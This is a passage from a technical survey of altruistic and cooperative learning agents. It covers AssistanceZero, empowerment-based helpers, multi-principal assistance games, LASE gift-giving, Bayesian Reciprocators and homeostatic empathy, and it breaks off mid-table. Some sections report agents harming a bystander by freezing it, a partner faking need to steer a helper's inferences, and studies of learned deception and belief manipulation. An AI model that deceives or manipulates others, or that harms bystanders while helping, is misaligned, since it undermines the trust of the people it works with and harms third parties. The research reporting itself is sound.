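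AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and what happens after each move. A helper knows neither, because both depend on what the human wants. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave their network four outputs:

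- the probability of choosing each action
- the expected return
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next

The search uses the last two to simulate the results of the helper's actions. With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero helper built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO helper. It did just as well when the search was turned off after training, so the advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

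The training depends on a realistic simulated human. Simulated humans that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose to combine imitation with search, which did well on both speed and prediction. They then compared AssistanceZero with two helpers they trained in much the same way as current AI assistants.

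| Helper | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated human | House built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the human will do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the helper that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

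These results show that assistance games can work at scale, although the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes provably optimal learning as an open problem and proposes methods for a subclass, communication games. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as actions and a hidden description of the task as θ. REVOIR uses the same framework to decide when to ask, but doesn't train the model.

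### Helping by keeping options open

The Minecraft helper benefits from the fact that there is a blueprint. People may not know what they want, or may change their minds. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, therefore designed a helper that doesn't infer a reward at all. It tries to give the other agent, the leader, as many choices as possible. The simplest measure of choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps:

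C(s_t) = |range(S_{t+n} | s_t)|

S_{t+n} is the leader's state n steps later, and its range is the set of states that have nonzero probability under the leader's policy. The helper maximises the discounted sum of C. Suppose B is in a room with 5 positions and the door leads to 20 more. Opening the door raises C from 5 to 25 if n is large enough for B to reach all 25 positions. If n is too small for B to get through the doorway, opening the door does not change C.

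Counting states is impractical in large environments, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also used the entropy of the leader's future state, which measures how unpredictable that state is. In their larger experiments, they used only the entropy of the leader's next action. This shortcut gives a score of zero to a leader that is certain to take one excellent option and a high score to one that hesitates between four bad options.

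In the first experiment, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and its discount factor, the weight it gave to later steps, was high enough. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. With a short look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the leader's way to the apple because a dead end offers few choices. With a longer look-ahead, it stayed out of the way.

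In a foraging game, a leader and its helper had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's true reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than with helpers trained on its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the true reward changed only when the leader was caught, whereas the leader's amount of choice, which the helpers were trained to increase, gave them feedback at every step. In both games, the researchers calculated the helpers' reward directly from the leader's policy, which a real helper would have to estimate from the leader's behaviour.

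### Helping through empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its future by how much information its actions carry about its future states. If B has two equally likely actions that lead to two different rooms, knowing the action reveals the room, and B's empowerment is 1 bit. If a locked door means that B ends up in the same room either way, B's empowerment is 0. An agent can also have many possible futures without being able to choose among them. For example, a lift that stops at a random floor can take its passenger to any floor, but the passenger has no control over which one.

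Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed a helper that increases a person's empowerment. In some cases, it avoided the mistakes that goal inference can lead to when the person's goal is ambiguous or missing from the helper's list of possible goals. But it was sensitive to its settings. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it in the door and dead-end tasks with three look-ahead lengths, and it did not both open the door and leave the dead end clear at any of them.

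Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger environments. Their helper maximises

Σ γ^t · I(a_human; s_future | s_t)

I is the information that the human's current action carries about a later state, given how the human and the helper usually behave. The helper learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the human's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more control the human has.

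Myers and colleagues also proved that high empowerment guarantees a lower bound on the human's average reward, provided that the human acts roughly rationally and can reach every state, and that the helper looks far enough ahead. The average is over goals spread evenly across all possible states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for a person with a particular goal.

They tested the helper in three Overcooked kitchens with a simulated human cook. The table shows the average reward.

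| Kitchen | Empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Inferred reward | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped kitchen, a helper that acted on an inferred reward did worse than one that moved at random. This shows how harmful a bad inference can be, but the comparison covers only one inference method, which recovers the reward from a learned Q-function. AssistanceZero might have done much better.

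In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the future while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when there is a decision to make. For each point in a program, they found the longest continuation whose probability under a language model was high enough, and trained the assistant to suggest only that. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one that could write up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, which may account for some of the preference. All the tasks were programming puzzles, and most other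 software is less predictable.

### Inferred goals or preserved options?

Suppose A can open only one of two doors for B. The left door leads to one room and the right door to ten, and B wants something in one of the eleven. If A knows nothing else, the right door leads to what B wants with probability 10/11. A helper that counts options and a helper that infers goals would both open the right door.

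Then B tries the handle of the left door. Suppose B is 20 times as likely to do this if it wants the room on the left. The probability that it wants that room rises from 1/11 to 2/3, so the helper that infers goals opens the left door, while the helper that counts options still opens the right one. But if B tries every handle it passes, A has misjudged what trying a handle means, and counting options would have been the safer policy.

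Preserving options therefore works best when the helper knows little about the other agent's goal, while inferring that goal works best when the agent's behaviour is informative and the helper interprets it correctly. Myers and colleagues' measure falls between the two approaches because it depends on how the human behaves.

A helper that preserves a person's options fails most clearly when the person wants to give some up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. A child limits where they can go on holiday, but a helper should not try to stop them from having one. An assistance-game helper has no bias towards keeping options open, because it values them only as a means to what the person wants.

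### Harm to bystanders

Neither kind of helper gives any weight to third parties. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a bystander who shares a small grid with the user and the helper. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and the helper can move boxes that block their way. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with a helper that acted at random.

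| What the helper can do | Helper maximises the user's empowerment | Helper infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any loss of empowerment. A helper that benefited bystanders as often as it harmed them would therefore score about 50%, and the figures in the last row are the most informative. Yang and colleagues suggest that the helper that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment helper assumed that the bystander would move at random and planned around it, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

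Some of the harm came from the helper doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the helper had no reason to move the box.

The researchers also tried a helper that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only helper had disempowered the bystander, switching to this helper raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and did not change it significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The sum weights both people equally, but there is no obvious right weight for the bystander. A helper with no goal of its own therefore still needs something like λ when its actions affect more than one person.

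### A helper that needs maintenance or serves several people

A purely altruistic agent looks after itself only as a means of helping others. Suppose a robot can stop to recharge, which reduces its owner's reward by 1 now but lets the robot add 10 later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, recharging is worthwhile only if the benefit comes within 21 steps. If it comes later, the robot lets its battery run down. The designer can make the robot look further ahead, count repairs as losses to the owner, or give the robot some reward for its own upkeep. This last option matters more if the robot can die.

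Serving several people creates a different problem, because they may have reasons to mislead the helper. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a helper that learns what each person wants and then maximises the sum of their rewards.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Stew | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The helper should make stew. But if Ana acts as though stew is worth nothing to her, its apparent total falls to 4 and the helper makes soup. Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 2. Fickinger and colleagues note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here, so the helper can't expect to find a general rule under which people always do best by showing their true preferences.

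People have less reason to mislead the helper if they have to show their preferences through choices that matter to them. To convince the helper that stew is worthless to her, Ana might have to refuse it when there is nothing else to eat, losing 5 to gain 1 later. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough part of the total reward themselves before the helper starts helping. This protection weakens as the helper does more for them.

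Even when Ana and Ben are honest, the helper will make soup if it overestimates all of Ana's rewards by a factor of ten, because soup then appears to be worth 62 and stew 54.

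## How can an agent that cares about others avoid being exploited?

Ana has to act against her own preferences for a while to mislead a helper about what she wants. Exploiting an agent with a fixed positive λ is easier, because a partner only has to accept its help and give none back.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating always lowers a player's own reward by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 1.2. Each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent with λ = 0.5 cooperates in every round because 0.5 is above the threshold of 1/6. The table shows what happens over 100 rounds.

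| First player | Second player | First player's return | Second player's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| λ = 0.5 | Always defects | −20 | 120 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 0 | 0 |

The agent with λ = 0.5 does better by its own standard if it keeps cooperating with a defector. It values that outcome at −20 + 0.5 × 120 = 40, and mutual defection at 0. But its partner earns 20 more by defecting than by cooperating, so a partner that learns will learn to defect, and the pair will earn 100 instead of 200.

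### Why altruists are reluctant to punish

A tit-for-tat agent protects itself by refusing to cooperate with a partner that defects. This is harder for an agent that cares about its partner, because each round of refusal saves the agent 0.2 but deprives the partner of 1.2, a net loss of 1.2λ − 0.2 by the agent's own objective. If the refusal leads the partner to cooperate, the agent gains 1.2 and the partner loses 0.2 in each later round, which is worth 1.2 − 0.2λ to the agent.

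| λ | Loss from each round of refusal | Gain from each round of the partner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0.5, two rounds of refusal are worthwhile even if they lead to only one round of cooperation, but at λ = 3, each round of refusal has to lead to almost six rounds of cooperation to be worthwhile. A purely altruistic agent (w = 1) never refuses, because it cares only about its partner's reward, and its partner is better off defecting. A partner that knows the agent's λ can work out when refusal isn't worthwhile for the agent and ignore the threat.

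*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists in families have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. An altruist may also do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. For example, a parent who can't refuse to rescue a spendthrift child might spend the family savings early, so that nothing is left for a rescue.

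Bowles and Hwang found a similar problem in groups whose members contribute to a shared project and can punish those who don't. Altruism towards everyone weakens the motive to punish, so defectors are punished less and contributions can fall. The harm is greater when members are strongly motivated to reciprocate.

One solution is to let λ depend on how the partner behaves. The sympathy-based agent of Senadeera and colleagues also varies λ, but according to which agent is better off. At c = 1, its λ should never fall below 0.37, so the agent would keep cooperating with the defector in this game.

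### Giving in proportion to help received

Kong and colleagues designed LASE, short for Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy. At every step, a LASE agent gives part of its reward to each partner, depending on how much that partner's latest action helped it. The fraction it gives is

g = [Q(what the partner did) − Σ P(a′) · Q(the partner does a′ instead)] / [(N − 1) · (Q_max − Q_min)]

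Q is the agent's own Q-function for the actions of all N agents, and only the partner's action varies in the formula. P(a′) is the probability the agent assigned to the partner choosing a′. The sum is therefore the value the agent expected, and the numerator is how much better things went than expected. Q_max and Q_min are the values of the partner's most and least helpful actions. If g is negative, the agent sets it to zero.

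Suppose A can reach its goal only if B holds down a release. A's Q-value is 10 if B helps and 2 if it doesn't. A expects B to help with probability 0.25, so the expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. If B helps, A gives B (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75%, of its own reward. If B doesn't help, A gives it nothing. If A had been 95% sure that B would help, it would have given B only 5%.

To calculate P, the agent has to predict the behaviour of partners whose views it can't see. The perspective-taking module uses two neural networks for this: one turns the agent's own view into a guess at what the partner sees, and the other predicts an action from that guess. The first is trained similarly to EMOTE's Imagination Network, balancing correct predictions of the partner's actions against keeping the imagined view close to a real one. The second learns from the agent's own reward, so it predicts what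 the agent itself would do in the imagined position.

The gifts are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gives, it loses. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a fraction g₁₂ of its reward and receives a fraction g₂₁ of agent 2's, agent 1 learns to maximise

(1 − g₁₂) · r₁ + g₂₁ · r₂

Agent 1's λ is therefore g₂₁/(1 − g₁₂), which is zero if agent 2 gives nothing, however much agent 1 gives away. A LASE agent gives generously, but its policy takes a partner's reward into account only when the partner shares some of it.

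LASE estimates what its partners will do and how friendly they are, meaning how much their actions benefit the agent. It also doesn't infer what they want. If B couldn't help A, A would give B nothing and have no reason to open a door for it.

### LASE in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula means that the agent gives a partner that cooperates a fraction equal to 1 minus the predicted probability of cooperation, and gives nothing to a partner that defects. Kong and colleagues compare this to the particular happiness people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. The drawback is that the gifts that make cooperation worthwhile shrink as cooperation becomes more predictable.

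With the payoffs above, Kong and colleagues' learning equations balance when each agent expects the other to cooperate with a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. In training, two LASE agents cooperated with a probability of about 0.93, perhaps because each agent's predictions lagged behind the other's behaviour. They reached this level faster and more steadily than LOLA agents, while ordinary self-interested learners ended up defecting.

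The LASE analysis covers two LASE agents, but the same equations also apply to a LASE agent and a self-interested learner. The learner gives no gifts, so the LASE agent has a λ of 0 and defects. The learner cooperates as long as the gifts exceed the 0.2 it loses, so its probability of cooperating again settles at 0.83. Each time it cooperates, the LASE agent receives 1.2 and passes on a sixth of this, which just covers the learner's loss. The LASE agent averages 0.83 per round and the learner 0. The LASE agent is well protected, but it gets nearly all the benefit of its partner's cooperation.

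### LASE in larger games

Kong and colleagues also trained LASE agents in four larger games, with five runs for each learner. Two were the Coin Game and a version of Clean Up in which agents have to walk to the waste to remove it. The third was a stag hunt, in which each of four agents can catch a hare for a reward of 1 or join others to catch a stag worth 10 in total. In the fourth, clearing a snowdrift gives all four agents a reward of 6 but takes 4 from the agent that clears it, so each prefers to let another agent do it.

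LASE agents came close to the maximum total reward in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Agents with a shared team reward did better than LASE agents in every game except the stag hunt. There, an agent leaves the game after its first catch and misses any team reward from later catches, so the team-reward agents tended to wait too long.

The researchers then tested larger versions of two games with eight agents. The table shows the total reward.

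| Learner | Clean Up | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Rewarded for influencing others' actions | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| LIO (learned payments) | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Self-interested | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LASE had a large advantage in Clean Up but almost none over inequity aversion in the snowdrift game.

In the four-agent games, total reward was about the same whether agents used perspective-taking to predict their partners' actions or assumed that partners act at random. However, agents that used perspective-taking gave away 11 to 35% less, depending on the game.

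Gifts also spread the rewards of cleaning. In one run of Clean Up with four agents, a single agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but the other three gave it more than they gave one another. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, LASE scored 0.80 and agents trained on the team reward scored 0.50. Self-interested learners scored 0.82, but they earned almost no reward.

Two experiments in Clean Up tested exploitation directly. In the first, one LASE agent played with an agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the apple collector. This is probably because its prediction network learns from the LASE agent's own reward, which cleaning doesn't increase, so the network keeps underestimating how much the cleaner will clean. If the network predicted the cleaning accurately, the cleaner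 should receive little.

In the second test, one agent played with three self-interested learners for 30,000 episodes. When that agent had learned to maximise the group's total reward, it did all the cleaning and got no apples. When it used LASE, its gifts led one of the learners to clean, and the LASE agent ate apples with the other two, who did no cleaning. The LASE agent therefore avoided being exploited, and the group's total reward was about the same in both cases.

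An agent can sometimes do better by sharing with a selfish partner than by refusing to share. *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) models two players that take turns at random to gather food, as vampire bats do. Whoever gathers can split the food equally or keep most of it. A player that gets too little becomes exhausted and can't gather. Both players care only about their own food (λ = 0). If one gathers more often, under some conditions it does best by keeping most of its food while the other does best by sharing equally. The generous player needs its partner to stay healthy, so starving it in retaliation would leave the generous player with less food later.

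### Caring only about those who reciprocate

The Bayesian Reciprocator adjusts λ itself. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, define its objective as

own reward + Σ (reward of partner j) · (probability that j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator)

The agent's λ towards each partner is its belief that the partner has the same objective. The agent knows everyone's rewards and infers only how much they care about others. Most agents with an inferred reward have to solve the reverse problem.

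The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types it considers. After every action, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that each type chooses the action that best serves that type's objective, apart from occasional errors.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator. He and Alice can each give up 1 to let the other gain 3, so Bob gives when his λ is above 1/3. He thinks Alice might be a Bayesian Reciprocator too, or she might be selfish (λ = 0) or altruistic towards everyone (λ = 1). He also thinks people make errors 2.5% of the time. The method then gives these values.

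| What Alice has done | Bob's λ towards Alice | Does Bob give? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | Yes |
| Gave | 0.66 | Yes |
| Refused | 0.02 | No |
| Gave, then refused | 0.50 | Yes |
| Gave after Bob had refused her | 0.02 | No |

A single refusal at the start ends Bob's generosity, but he treats the same refusal after a gift as a possible error. If errors were more common, he would also judge a first refusal less harshly. At an error rate of 30%, a first refusal would reduce his λ to 0.26 instead of 0.02.

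The last row of the table shows a drawback of the design. If Alice gives to someone who has just refused her, Bob concludes that she is altruistic towards everyone and stops giving to her, because he values only the rewards of other Bayesian Reciprocators. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this agent a "parochial cooperator". In practice, Bob takes longer to recognise an altruist than a selfish partner, because altruists and Bayesian Reciprocators both begin by cooperating.

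Bob also has to interpret Alice's refusals in light of what she believes about him. If he refused first, a Bayesian Reciprocator in her position would refuse too. Modelling what Alice thinks Bob thinks, and so on, soon becomes impractical. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead have each pair of players track what an outsider would believe after seeing everything both players have seen.

### Which strategies spread

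Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution. In most simulations, ten players decided whether to give up some reward to benefit others, with different amounts and options each time. The average gift lowered the giver's reward by 1 and raised the recipient's by 6. Players with higher returns were more likely to be copied, so their types spread.

Selfish players were the most common type when pairs met for one or two decisions, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs met for three or more. With nine decisions, Bayesian Reciprocators did better than selfish players as long as the error rate was below 0.3.

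Bayesian Reciprocators also succeeded when players never met twice, as long as everyone could see enough of their decisions. With full visibility, cooperation survived even when players chose the wrong action more than 20% of the time. It was much more sensitive to errors in what players saw, and selfish players took over once these errors reached 7.5%. If Bob misperceives an action, he and Alice form different beliefs, but each assumes the other saw the same thing.

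In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the competitors included tit-for-tat, more forgiving versions of it, and strategies designed for extortion. Without Bayesian Reciprocators, constant defection was the most successful strategy in most conditions. Once added, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type for nearly every combination of settings tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down at error rates above 0.1, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator could tolerate two to three times as many errors.

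These results are impressive, but the Bayesian Reciprocator had an advantage it wouldn't have in the real world. Its initial list of types of partner included every competitor in the simulation.

### Concern that others can see

Economists have used a simpler method to study whether altruism can survive. They give agents different values of λ, let each maximise its own objective, and assume that the agents with the highest own reward multiply. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of this work. An altruist sometimes gives up reward, which a selfish agent never does, but its concern for others can also change how they treat it, so it will not necessarily lose.

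In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) found that the answer depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if one agent has more reason to make an effort when the other does, and substitutes if it has less reason to.

For example, suppose two agents each choose an effort, x and y, and the first agent's own reward is

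x · (10 + 0.5y − x)

The second agent's reward has the same form. The table compares selfish agents with caring ones, whose λ is 1/3. When λ is hidden, both agents expect to meet the population's most common type, which in each row is the partner's type.

| Agent | Its partner | Agent's own reward if both can see λ | Agent's own reward if neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 44.4 | 44.4 |
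| Caring | Selfish | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Selfish | Caring | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Caring | Caring | 46.9 | 46.9 |

When its partner can see λ, the caring agent earns more than a selfish one would, whoever the partner is. It works harder than is best for itself, and the partner responds by working harder too. When λ is hidden, the partner doesn't respond, so the extra effort is wasted and selfish agents do better.

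If 0.5y becomes −0.5y, each agent's effort harms the other, and an agent can gain by being visibly hostile. An agent with a λ of −0.2 earns 16.07 against a selfish partner, slightly more than the 16.00 that two selfish agents each earn. If both are hostile, they earn only 15.6 each, but an agent that became selfish again would earn even less. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* (Bolle, 2000) and *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov) extended Bester and Güth's model to such cases, according to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Possajennikov also showed that only selfish preferences are stable when agents can't observe one another's preferences.

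Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that even a small chance of seeing another agent's preferences perfectly can upset an otherwise stable outcome. In a population that hunts hares, for instance, a few newcomers could hunt a stag together whenever they recognised each other, and hunt hares otherwise. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that this strategy doesn't work if the signal about preferences is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it, because a faint hint that the other hunter is a newcomer doesn't justify the risk of hunting the stag.

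According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, earlier models of this kind produced cooperation only if preferences were public or if cooperators were especially likely to meet one another. The Bayesian Reciprocator needs neither condition because it infers preferences from behaviour. However, it does need at least three decisions per pair, or an audience, because with less evidence its λ is effectively hidden.

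### Pretending to be needy or friendly

An agent that infers what others want gives them a reason to influence its inferences. Suppose A gives B's reward a weight of λ = 0.2 and loses 1 by opening the door, so it opens the door if it estimates B's gain at more than 5. B would gain only 0.5, but it can make A overestimate this by waiting at the door, which loses B 0.1. If A is fooled and opens the door, B ends up 0.4 better off, but their combined reward falls by 0.6.

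Agents that estimate rewards from behaviour are the most vulnerable to this trick. The sympathy-based agent has a further weakness, because its λ rises when the other agent seems worse off. Mohamed and colleagues' agents are harder to fool with exaggerated behaviour because they judge what happens to others by their own rewards and ignore what others appear to want.

Agents that reward friendliness have a different weakness, in that they can encourage partners to be unreliable. A LASE agent gives the most when a partner helps it unexpectedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that cooperates with probability p receives an average fraction of p(1 − p) of the LASE agent's reward, which is highest when p is 0.5.

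Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". This holds for the types that the agent considers, but not for every possible partner. Suppose Alice alternates between giving and refusing, starting by giving. Bob's λ then switches between 0.66 and 0.5, so he gives every time. Over two rounds Alice earns 5 and Bob 1, whereas each would earn 4 if both always gave. Bob would soon recognise the pattern if his list of types included an agent that alternates. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn new types.

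Research on deception shows that agents can take others' beliefs into account when they plan. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), players with secret roles assume that the others update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose actions according to what those actions will reveal. An action that would otherwise expose a player's role may be safe if the others don't know what the player has seen. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), an agent models its partner's reasoning more deeply than the partner models the agent's, so it can steer the partner's beliefs and behaviour. In the proposed defence, the partner watches for behaviour that doesn't fit its expectations.

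No published experiment appears to have tested a partner that learns to look needy or friendly in order to exploit an agent with a mixed objective. Kong and colleagues came closest when they tested the LASE agent with three self-interested learners, which were free to discover any behaviour that attracted gifts. One learned to clean, but none could model how LASE decided what to give.

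## When does caring about others help agents survive?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent that helped another gave up points. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied agents that can starve. Each agent has an internal energy level and a set point, which is the level it tries to maintain. Its drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the set point, and its reward is the reduction in drive at each step:

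r = β · (D before the step − D after it)

Here β only scales the reward. Eating when hungry earns a reward and getting hungrier brings a penalty, but an agent that stays at its set point earns nothing.

### Three environments and four kinds of agent

The food-sharing environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and the other, the partner, can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy turns Low with probability 0.1 at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. At every step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

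In the grid environment, food lies at the right end of a row of five positions and the partner sits at the left end. The possessor must fetch the food and can then eat it or carry it to the partner. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive is the square of the energy. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

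In the two-dimensional environment, both agents can move, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move, and occasional accidents reduce an agent's energy to that level. Energy falls by 0.001 per step, so an injured agent dies after about 300 steps unless its partner brings food.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions.

| Condition | Agent sees its partner's energy | Weight on the partner's drive |
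|---|---|---|
| None | No | λ = 0 |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | λ = 0 |
| Affective empathy | No | λ = 0.5 |
| Full empathy | Yes | λ = 0.5 |

They write the weight as w, but it is λ, because the agent's own drive keeps a weight of 1.

### Seeing need without acting on it

In all three environments, agents with λ = 0 didn't learn to help, even when they could see that their partner was starving. Possessors in the food-sharing environment rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. With λ = 0.5, they passed food often, and both agents lived much longer.

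The result for λ = 0 in the food-sharing environment follows from the rules. Yoshida and Man (2024) point out in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* that a possessor that eats always has High energy afterwards, while one that passes the food risks having Low energy. The partner's hunger changes neither fact, so knowing about it doesn't help a selfish possessor.

A small weight λ on the partner's drive is enough to make the possessor favour passing food. The drive is 0.05 when energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. If the possessor is High and the partner is Low, passing food reduces the partner's drive by about 2.9 and has a 10% chance of raising the possessor's drive by the same amount. Counting only immediate rewards, passing is worthwhile when λ exceeds 0.1.

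Once possessors cared about their partner's energy, being able to see it affected how they shared food. Possessors with affective empathy alone couldn't tell when their partner was hungry, so they passed food indiscriminately and gave the partner more than it needed. Those with full empathy were more selective, passing food when the partner was Low.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) reproduced the central result with a much simpler agent that plans ahead but doesn't learn. In a one-step version of food sharing, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The possessor eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is higher.

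| Possessor's choice | Possessor's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|
| Eats (λ = 0) | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Passes the food (λ = 0.95) | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Passing moves 0.25 units of energy from one agent to the other without increasing the total, which explains why the threshold is so close to 1. The agent stopped helping when it was given an incorrect value for its partner's energy, so its choice depended on the partner's actual state and not merely on having an extra number in its objective.

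A self-interested agent has a reason to notice when its partner needs a favour if it expects the partner to return it. The partner in food sharing can't return anything, so these experiments don't show that selfish agents can never use what they see. But even when partners could reciprocate, Albarracin and colleagues found that agents with little concern for others mostly didn't cooperate.

### Why didn't the shared ending lead to sharing?

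The episode ends for both agents when either one starves, so a selfish possessor might seem to have a good reason to keep its partner alive. It has no such reason because its reward depends on changes in drive. Before discounting, these changes add up to

β · (D at the start − D at the end)

In the food-sharing environment, a possessor that starts High and always eats earns 0 at every step, so its total reward is 0 however long the episode lasts. It loses no reward if the partner starves and the episode ends.

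If the possessor were rewarded for surviving, even a completely selfish one would benefit from passing food occasionally. With a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, surviving indefinitely would be worth 100, while an episode that ended after 20 steps would be worth 18. Yoshida and Man's experiments therefore don't show that a shared fate generally fails to motivate sharing. Sanyal avoided the issue by letting the possessor's episode continue after the partner's death.

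In the two-dimensional environment, an agent has another selfish reason to rescue its partner, since it may later need rescuing itself. This reason is weak because each agent has an accident with probability 0.0005 per step while both can move, or about a 5% chance over 100 steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to anything much further away.

### Reading a partner's energy from its expressions

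In the experiments so far, the possessor received its partner's true energy level from the simulation, either as an observation or through its reward. Yoshida and Man then hid this level and gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that both agents can see. Both agents use the same fixed neural network to produce this expression from their energy, as animals of one species might share facial expressions.

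The possessor observes both its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn to reverse this network by training a decoder to predict its energy from its expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression, estimates the partner's drive from the decoded energy, and adds 0.5 times this estimate to its own drive.

Inverse reinforcement learning would have nothing to work with here, because the partner in the food-sharing and grid environments never acts.

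The following table shows how many steps both agents survived in the grid, averaged over 20 runs. The ranges cover two ways of showing the partner's state to the possessor, either as a raw expression or as a decoded energy level.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
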